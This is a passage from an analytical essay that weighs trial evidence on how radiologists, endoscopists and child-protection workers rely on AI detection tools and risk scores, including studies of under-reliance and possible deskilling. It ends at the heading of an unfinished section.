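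Supporters of the software disputed this. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, the radiologist Matthew Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found that the software raised sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. Another specialist objected that Fenton's later work still relied on film mammograms and that newer software made fewer false marks.

By 2015, researchers also had figures for digital mammograms, which American radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both in the 495,818 mammograms read with the software and in the 129,807 read without it. Specificity was almost identical too. Among 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They may have used it for harder cases, so the evidence that it did harm is weaker than the overall evidence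 that it had no benefit.

### Whether the software or its readers were to blame

Radiology Today explains why radiologists found the software's marks hard to trust. Among 1,000 women, about four have cancer, and a radiologist might miss one of the four. The software made about two false marks per woman, so there were about 2,000 false marks for the one that could prevent a missed cancer. Even if the software marked all four cancers, only about one mark in 500 would be on a cancer.

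Radiologists ignored most of the software's marks, including correct ones. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that they dismissed more than two-thirds of the correct marks. *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, an article in Diagnostic Imaging, describes results by Nishikawa in which about 600 false marks led to few extra recalls. Radiologists would have recalled 85 of 234 healthy women with the software and 76 without it. Nishikawa argued that radiologists could find more cancers by heeding correct marks, and that the software should show how likely each mark was to be cancer.

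Both sides were partly right, since the software was so poor that its users had learned to ignore it. But ignoring the marks cannot explain why sensitivity might be lower with the software than without it. In another experiment, readers who had the software found fewer cancers than 19 other readers who saw the same mammograms without it, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had not marked. So readers may have discounted the marks but still been somewhat reassured by their absence.

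### Double reading and interval cancers

Most European programmes use double reading, a safeguard that American screening usually lacks. Two radiologists judge each mammogram separately. If either finds something suspicious, the case can go to a consensus discussion, where radiologists review it together and decide whether to recall the woman. The discussion removes many false alarms, which is one reason Swedish programmes recall only about 2% of women.

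An interval cancer is a cancer that doctors diagnose between a clear screening examination and the next scheduled one. Readers missed some of these cancers when they were visible on the mammogram, while others grew afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Counting them takes years, but without the count nobody can tell whether a programme that finds more cancers is also missing more.

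### The MASAI trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial followed women long enough to count interval cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southern Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the AI group, two radiologists read the 7.2% of mammograms that the AI gave its top risk score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

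Readers could see the score from the start, but not the AI's marks, which appeared only on mammograms scoring 8 or more. They were instructed to recall any woman whose mammogram was in roughly the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines them with the earlier figures.

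| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

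Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. At 50 mammograms an hour, the reduction in readings would save one radiologist about 970 hours.

The main test was whether reading with AI led to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI "not worse" than double reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI narrowly met this standard. The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* ("Fewer missed cancer cases") suggests that it does. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) leads with a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but the difference is between 75 cases and 89, which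 could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is firmer. Sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. But it rose mainly because radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Chance may account for some of the difference. The rest is presumably due to cancers that were also present in the double-reading group but were not diagnosed within two years.

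Finding a cancer early helps a woman if it would later have become dangerous. If it never would have, she is treated unnecessarily, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Most of the extra cancers found with AI were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 23 more cancers that were still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, but no increase in the lowest-grade kind, which is the least likely to cause harm. The next screening round should help show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, because the AI group should have fewer cancers then if the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward.

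### What produced the gain in MASAI

The trial compared two complete screening procedures, so it cannot show how much the AI's marks contributed. The groups also differed in the number of readers, the scores readers could see and the instructions for the riskiest cases. To measure the effect of the marks alone, researchers would have to sort every mammogram in the same way and show the marks to a random half of the readers.

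The scores could have had a large effect by themselves. These are the figures for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI score | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 14.5% | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 2.8% | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 0.9% | 6 | about 5,000 |

Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence readers, and call this a "beneficial bias". Readers should recall women in the top-scoring group on less evidence than women in the bottom group, which is also the right strategy under signal detection theory for anyone who works with an alarm. The recall rates in the table fit this idea but do not prove it, because mammograms with high scores also look more suspicious to people.

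Two other findings suggest that readers' use of the AI mattered. Radiologists found 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group among the first 80,000 women in the trial, and 29% more among all the women. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more as recalled women turned out to have cancer, though the increase from 20% to 29% is small enough to be chance. They also point to two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI acted as a separate reader or sent cases to a consensus discussion. Those studies found only 4% to 5% more cancers, but they also used different software from MASAI.

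Even with their instructions, the MASAI radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest group. Hernström and colleagues see this as proof that radiologists need the final say, since recalling everyone in that group would have produced many false alarms. It could also mean that the radiologists dismissed some correct warnings. Among the first 490 women in the group, they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, a PPV of 72%. With a rate that high, some of the 301 women they did not recall may also have had cancer.

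### Under-reliance in the ScreenTrustCAD trial

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, shows in more detail how radiologists treat an AI's warnings. Two radiologists and an AI each judged the mammograms of 54,991 women in Stockholm, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results at that stage. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see who or what had flagged it. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues analysed these discussions in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025). The last column is calculated from their counts.

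| Flagged by | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer (PPV) | Cancers found per 1,000 discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 97 |
| Two radiologists only | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 283 |

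The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women it recalled, those flagged only by the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer. This looks like under-reliance on the AI, because a panel that required the same chance of cancer before every recall would probably have recalled more of the AI's cases and fewer of the radiologists'. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' view that the panel showed "differential reliance" on the AI and on fellow radiologists, which may have hidden part of the AI's benefit.

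The PPV cannot prove this, because it describes only the women whom the panel recalled. Suppose that none of the other 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged had cancer. In that case, the panel found all 19 cancers, with 67 false alarms, and recalling more women would have found no more. Now suppose that 40 of those women had cancer. In that case, the panel missed two-thirds of the cancers that only the AI had flagged. The recall rate and the PPV are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow the women who were not recalled and count their interval cancers, which Dembrower and colleagues planned to do. They also accept that the AI may respond to signs that are hard for a radiologist to see. A panel that looks again and finds nothing may have no good way to tell a subtle cancer from a false alarm.

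When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panel recalled more than half of the women, and 351 of the 360 recalled were healthy. When the AI had flagged the mammogram too, one recalled woman in three had cancer. The absence of an AI flag was therefore strong evidence that a woman was healthy, but the panel seems to have made little use of it. Whether it should have is a separate question, since dismissing all 360 women would have missed nine cancers.

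### AI as a third reader

In a German study, the panel treated the AI's cases differently. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, kept both human readers and added the AI algorithm that MASAI had used. The study covered 15,356 women in one screening unit. The two radiologists did not see the AI's results until the consensus discussion.

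| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases discussed | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

Using the AI led to the detection of ten more cancers, an increase of 9.5%, but also to 861 more discussions and 149 more recalls. The German panel thus recalled 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, nearly four times the share in Stockholm. But it found about 12 cancers per 1,000 of these women, hardly more than Stockholm's 10. If the Stockholm panel had been dismissing large numbers of visible cancers, the German panel should have found many more, because it recalled women so much more readily. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different software and the German figure depends on ten cancers, but it suggests that the Stockholm panel missed fewer cancers through under-reliance on the AI than one might expect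 from the PPVs.

The type of cancer matters too. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged in Germany were of a kind that usually grows slowly, so some might never have harmed the women. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues warn that replacing a radiologist with AI might lead a programme to miss more aggressive cancers, but note that their numbers are small and that the pattern did not appear in MASAI. They had no data on interval cancers.

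ScreenTrustCAD tested using AI to replace one or both of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The AI as the only reader found 2% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. In both arrangements, radiologists still decided whom to recall.

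Two large studies tested AI as an aid to radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered over 463,000 women in Germany's national programme. Radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI, and the recall rate was no worse, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography Study Shows Merits of AI for Improving Breast Cancer Detection*. The study was not randomised, so the women or radiologists in the two groups may have differed. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. This study is the closest of these to American practice, and its result contrasts with those for the older software, which brought no gain.

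*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using the pooled result, because the trials addressed different questions. MASAI is the relevant trial for a programme that wants to save radiologists' time. A programme with capacity for more discussions and recalls might prefer a third reader.

### Why programmes gain when experiments find harm

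The results from these programmes seem to conflict with the Nottingham experiment, in which readers using AI found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. This is partly because the AI misses a much smaller share of cancers in ordinary screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined old mammograms from Norway and found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Only the other 13%, which got lower scores, are cancers that readers could find without AI but might miss when using it.

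These figures allow a rough estimate of how many cancers readers in MASAI could have missed because of the AI. Double reading found 262 cancers, and 13% of those is 34. The Nottingham readers lost 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have found in such cases. The same rate of loss in MASAI would be about 15 cancers, and probably fewer, because the AI also marked suspicious areas at scores of 8 and 9. A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed within an overall gain of 76 cancers. So the trial shows that the AI helped more than it harmed, but not that readers resisted its errors.

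A second reader also reduces the harm from cancers the AI misses. In Stockholm and in the German third-reader study, both radiologists judged the mammogram before they knew the AI's result, so the lack of an AI flag could not discourage them from flagging a cancer. They flagged 18 cancers in Stockholm and 13 in Germany that the AI had missed. MASAI offers less protection because it removed the second reader from mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, the range that contains the AI's misses, and the remaining reader knew that the AI had scored the woman as low-risk.

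Sorting also changes prevalence. In the top group of MASAI, at least 7% of women had cancer, which is far below the two-thirds in the Nottingham test set but more than ten times the rate in the whole programme. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so readers may have become better at finding the cancers in this group, which contained 85% of all those found at screening. Among the women with lower scores, readers found only one cancer per 1,000. The same effect should make readers more likely to miss a cancer in this group, although it contains fewer cancers.

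The total number of interval cancers in MASAI is some evidence that such misses were uncommon. For a more precise test, the researchers could run the AI on the stored mammograms of women in the double-reading group, and then compare the rates of interval cancer among low-scoring women in the two groups. If low scores and the loss of the second reader lead radiologists to miss cancers, the rate should be higher in the AI group.

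## Colonoscopy aids and unaided skill

A Polish study of colonoscopy has cast doubt on the assumption that clinicians working without AI perform as well as they did before it arrived. Trials of AI in breast screening rely on this assumption when they compare readers who have the AI with readers who don't.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and can usually remove them during the procedure. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (any growth on the lining), and some systems also sound an alert. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) explain in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors miss some polyps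 because the camera never shows them and others because they don't recognise them on the screen. The software can help only with polyps that the camera shows.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. European guidelines set a minimum of 25% for screening and American guidelines set 35%, according to Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. They add that each extra percentage point is associated with about a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing before the next examination.

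The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. If half of a doctor's patients have an adenoma and she finds at least one in 60% of those patients, her rate is 30%. It would fall to 24% if she became less observant and found adenomas in only 48% of those patients, or if her skill stayed the same but only 40% of her patients had an adenoma.

### Trials and routine use

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with over 36,000 patients, in which AI software raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In some trials, doctors examined each patient twice in a row to see what the first examination had missed. The 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the share of adenomas missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1%. Detection of advanced growths, which are more likely to become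 cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7% of patients.

Other results are less favourable, including some from randomised trials.

| Setting | Type of study | Detection rate with AI | Detection rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hospitals in Europe and Canada | Randomised trial | 38.4% | 37.7% |
| Asia-Pacific trial | Randomised trial | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| Stanford outpatient unit | Three months of routine use | 40.1% | 41.8% |
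| Rural American centre | Before and after introduction | 35.8% | 30.1% |

The first row comes from *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (2024), the second from an abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, and the third from Zhou's own hospital, which stopped using the software. The gain in the last row, from *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, is based on only three doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues also describe two studies. In one, by Nehme and colleagues, doctors could choose whether to use the software. They switched it on in 52.1% of examinations, and detection did not improve. In the other, by Levy and colleagues, detection fell after a busy centre introduced the software.

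Doctors in trials know that researchers are watching, which *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, mentions as a weakness of randomised trials. This could explain the larger gains in trials only if doctors try harder with the software than without it, because being watched should also make them more careful when the software is off, which would shrink the difference. They may try harder with it, since they can tell whether it is on.

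Doctors in routine practice may also ignore the boxes. Some doctors in a Norwegian trial found the alert sound disturbing and the false marks tiring. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* suggests that errors and excessive alerts make doctors reluctant to act on the software's output, much as false alarms do with baggage screeners. Other doctors may have little room to improve. In the Asia-Pacific trial, doctors found adenomas in over half of patients without AI. A high starting rate cannot explain the result in Europe and Canada, where the rate without AI was close to the average in the pooled trials.

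In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 trial, most of the additional adenomas found with the software were tiny, and doctors found about as many advanced ones with it as without it. The link between detection rates and later cancer comes from comparing doctors, and a thorough doctor probably finds additional dangerous growths as well as tiny ones. Software that mainly helps find tiny ones may therefore prevent fewer cancers than the 3% figure implies. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using the software also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a type whose removal does not prevent cancer. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software in 2025, because the evidence on cancers and deaths was so uncertain.

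### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the software.

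| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the additional missed growths were probably less dangerous ones.

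Budzyń and colleagues point out that a drop in doctors' unaided performance could make the software look better in trials than it is. A trial run at these centres after AI was introduced would have shown the detection rate rising from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, a gain of 2.9 percentage points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance. Zhou replies that applying this explanation to the published trials requires checking whether the doctors in each comparison group had already been using AI.

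### Patients, workload and chance

The researchers did not assign doctors or centres at random to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists who needed a colonoscopy for other reasons. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, which would also explain why the detection rate with AI was below the earlier rate without it.

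Budzyń and colleagues answer that the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. But the later group was also slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and age mattered more than sex. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the fall, giving an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The adjustment was fairly crude, since it only divided patients into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them.

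Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suspects that a heavier workload lowered detection, because examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and tired or hurried doctors would find less. However, these counts leave out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total work may have grown much less. The earlier count may not measure workload at all. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations, which would be a strange coincidence unless each had aimed to supply about 200. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped settle the question.

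Chance may have enlarged the fall. The detection rate dropped most at the centres where it had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients after AI was introduced. The five women account for about two-thirds of that shortfall, and it is hard to see why AI would affect them so much more than the men.

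The researchers also argue that a gradual change is unlikely, because doctors this experienced would hardly change in a few months. Osmani uses the same reasoning against their conclusion, arguing that it is equally hard to believe that doctors lost a skill they had held for 27 years in three months. In a reply printed alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), the Polish team described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

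### Later tests in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report the best test so far in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures are the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

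| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not smaller falls, which are also consistent with the Polish data.

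Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the software was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. An effect that disappears soon after removal would show up in Poland but not in Norway. Pedersen and colleagues also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, perhaps because they gave it little attention, which would have given them less opportunity to become dependent on it.

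A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years while they worked with and without AI. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the study compared over 4,700 matched examinations and found no decline in those done without AI. Doctors who already had detection rates of at least 25% improved, while the others stayed about the same. Some of the researchers had developed the software. The matching was also imperfect, since doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team attributes this partly to unmeasured differences between the patients. If sicker patients were more often examined without AI, that could have hidden a decline in the doctors' unaided work.

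*Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed research across clinical medicine and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. There is therefore little evidence on whether mammogram readers or other screeners also lose skill.

### Doctors who learn with AI

Experienced doctors learned to find polyps before the software existed. Trainees who start with it might never learn to search well without it. A before-and-after comparison could not detect this, because they have no earlier unaided skill to measure.

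Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. Each doctor then did 1,000 examinations unaided. Those trained with AI had a detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others, and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. Perhaps the frequent alerts had taught them to look more carefully. But the researchers had not assigned the training at random, and trainees' detection rates in other research ranged from 14% to 36%. With three doctors in each group, the five-point gap could reflect differences between the individual doctors rather than their training.

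Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials of trainees and other less experienced doctors. The software raised their detection rate by 6.9 percentage points but made no difference for advanced adenomas. These trials measured performance only while the software was on, so they cannot show how well the same doctors would do without it. People can complete a task with AI and learn less from it, as in an experiment by Anthropic that Lenharo (2026) describes in *Is AI ruining our skills?* Software engineers who had used an AI assistant on a coding task scored 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had worked without one. The less experienced Norwegian doctors could have a similar loss that is hidden by practice, because they had about 17 more months of it between the first and last phases and might have improved more without AI.

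### Telling lost skill from reduced attention

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the decline of a clinician's existing abilities through less independent practice. Lenharo describes a likely example from outside medicine, in which a group of accountants lost an automated system they had used for over a decade and found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Doctors might instead keep their ability but, out of habit, search less carefully when the software is off. Losing a skill, searching less carefully out of habit, and never learning the skill should each produce different results.

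| What has happened | Unaided work while AI is in use | After AI is removed | Test on recorded videos, with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | Gets worse gradually | Stays worse until practice restores it | Worse than before AI |
| Skill never gained | Improves less than that of trainees without AI | Stays behind those trainees at first | Worse than those trainees |
| Attention reduced | May get worse quickly | Recovers once old habits return | About the same as before AI |

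If the Polish fall was real, the evidence so far fits reduced attention better than lost skill. The fall happened within months, and the Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss. The Polish doctors also did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so they kept practising unaided. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the software was on. Gaze also changed slightly in the Nottingham mammogram experiment. But both changes occurred with AI present, and nobody has shown that they continue when it is off. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, told Science in Poland that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less or examined patients differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*.

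A trial could separate the explanations by randomly choosing which centres get the software first. Researchers would compare unaided examinations at both sets of centres over the same months to control for most changes in patients and season. They would also record inspection times, test every doctor on the same videos, and later withdraw the software to see whether detection recovered. For trainees, they would need to randomly assign the training method and include far more than six doctors.

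Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work without AI to keep doctors in practice, and that they track each doctor's results with and without AI separately. The first measure may not be enough, because the Polish centres were in effect already doing this when detection fell. The second would at least reveal a fall, whatever its cause, if the hospital also has figures from before it introduced the software.

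## Risk scores in child protection and bail courts

Child-protection workers and bail judges make decisions that depend on what people may do in future, so they can't check them with a laboratory test, as doctors can after removing a growth during a colonoscopy. American child-protection agencies handle about four million calls a year about suspected child abuse or neglect. They can't visit every family, so staff have to choose, often within minutes, which reports to investigate.

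Some child protection agencies give their staff a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates mainly from the family's past contact with public services. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a score used in a large Colorado county to predict whether officials will remove a child from home within two years. The predicted chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20.

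### Why following the score is not deciding well

The Colorado score leaves out the new allegation, so a child with no history gets a low score even if a teacher has just reported sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. The score is also high for a child with a long history when the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

Removal is also an imperfect measure of danger, because the agency itself decides which children to remove. If officials have been too quick to remove children from poor families, a model that predicts removals accurately will repeat their mistake.

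Even with a perfect forecast of danger, an agency would still need to know how much an investigation would reduce that danger. Suppose it has time for one more investigation. One child has a 30% chance of serious harm, but a caseworker already sees the family every week, and another investigation would lower the chance only to 29%. A second child has a 12% chance, which an investigation would lower to 6%. The agency should visit the second child, although the first is in more danger. In the Colorado county, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had a visit from investigators in the year before the new report.

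The usual measures of reliance fit this work badly because they count each piece of advice as right or wrong. A risk score of 17 is only a prediction, and a worker can believe it and still have good reason not to investigate. But a score can be plainly wrong if the software calculated it from the wrong data.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child protection hotline workers in August 2016. If the software rated any child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. A fault made some database queries return zero when the family did have a record, so the software displayed some wrong scores, though most were close to the correct ones.

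In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They left out calls that the county had to investigate by law.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| Mandatory flag, all calls | 66% |
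| Mandatory flag shown by mistake | 57% |

Workers did not follow the score blindly, since they investigated calls with wrongly low scores about twice as often as other calls with the same displayed score. But they did take the score into account, since they investigated 71% of calls whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, up from 58% before the software arrived.

The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence that workers resisted errors. The correct scores for mistakenly flagged calls were lower than those for other flagged calls, so workers would probably have investigated fewer of them anyway. To see whether the flag misled anyone, researchers need to compare these calls with similar unflagged calls.

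In a 2022 reanalysis with the same main title, the same team (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) found only 41 calls with a mistaken flag. The odds that workers would investigate these calls were about 2.4 times those for comparable calls without a flag, though the difference (*p* = 0.02) did not meet the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01. When workers investigated these calls, the county seemed less likely to offer the family services or reopen an old case, so the flag may have led to needless investigations.

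The evidence that workers avoided omission errors held up better. Calls with a wrongly low score had 1.7 times the odds of being investigated, compared with calls that had the same correct score and no error. Those investigations had 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case, so workers seem to have recognised families who needed attention. But the fault did not affect calls at random. Nobody knows how many of these families workers would have investigated if the software had shown the correct score, so some children may still have missed a visit because their score was wrongly low.

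The workers were well placed to catch errors because they had heard the call, could look up the family's correct records, and in many cases had learned the job before the score existed. New staff don't have that earlier experience. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found that the decisions of less experienced workers at a child-abuse hotline matched the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without it. Senior workers were also far more likely to investigate at any given score. The pattern doesn't show which group decided better, but it is a concern for agencies with high staff turnover, because once the senior staff leave, there may be nobody left who learned to judge a call without the score.

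### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies show how workers treated wrong scores, but not whether having scores made children safer. Grimon and Mills tested this in a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could look up the score for about half of the families, chosen at random, and recorded doing so in at least 73% of those cases. Using the score was optional, and the team's decisions had to be unanimous.

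The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment into a harm index, measured in standard deviations (SD). The table shows the index, some of its components and the share of children with extreme values.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 SD | 0.046 |
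| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The trial gives fairly good evidence that the score reduced harm, but it is less conclusive than the 21% figure suggests. The fall in injury admissions could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and other methods gave *p* values from 0.045 to 0.10. They had not planned the analysis of the worst 1% either, and it covers only about 20 children. All six kinds of visit fell, while visits for less urgent reasons did not, which supports a real effect.

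Whether or not they had the score, teams investigated about 30% of the children. At every score, they investigated nearly the same share with the software as without it, so the score did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. Anyone who measured reliance by agreement with the score would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

Yet teams with the score seem to have chosen different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, the harm index over the following months was 0.06 SD lower with the score than without it, although this difference could be due to chance. Because the software was assigned at random, children whose teams had the score started in about the same danger overall as those whose teams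 didn't. If the 70% whom teams with the score left alone were in 0.06 SD less danger, the 30% whom they investigated must have been in about 0.14 SD more. Total harm would then fall only if the investigations prevented some of it.

### How the score may have helped

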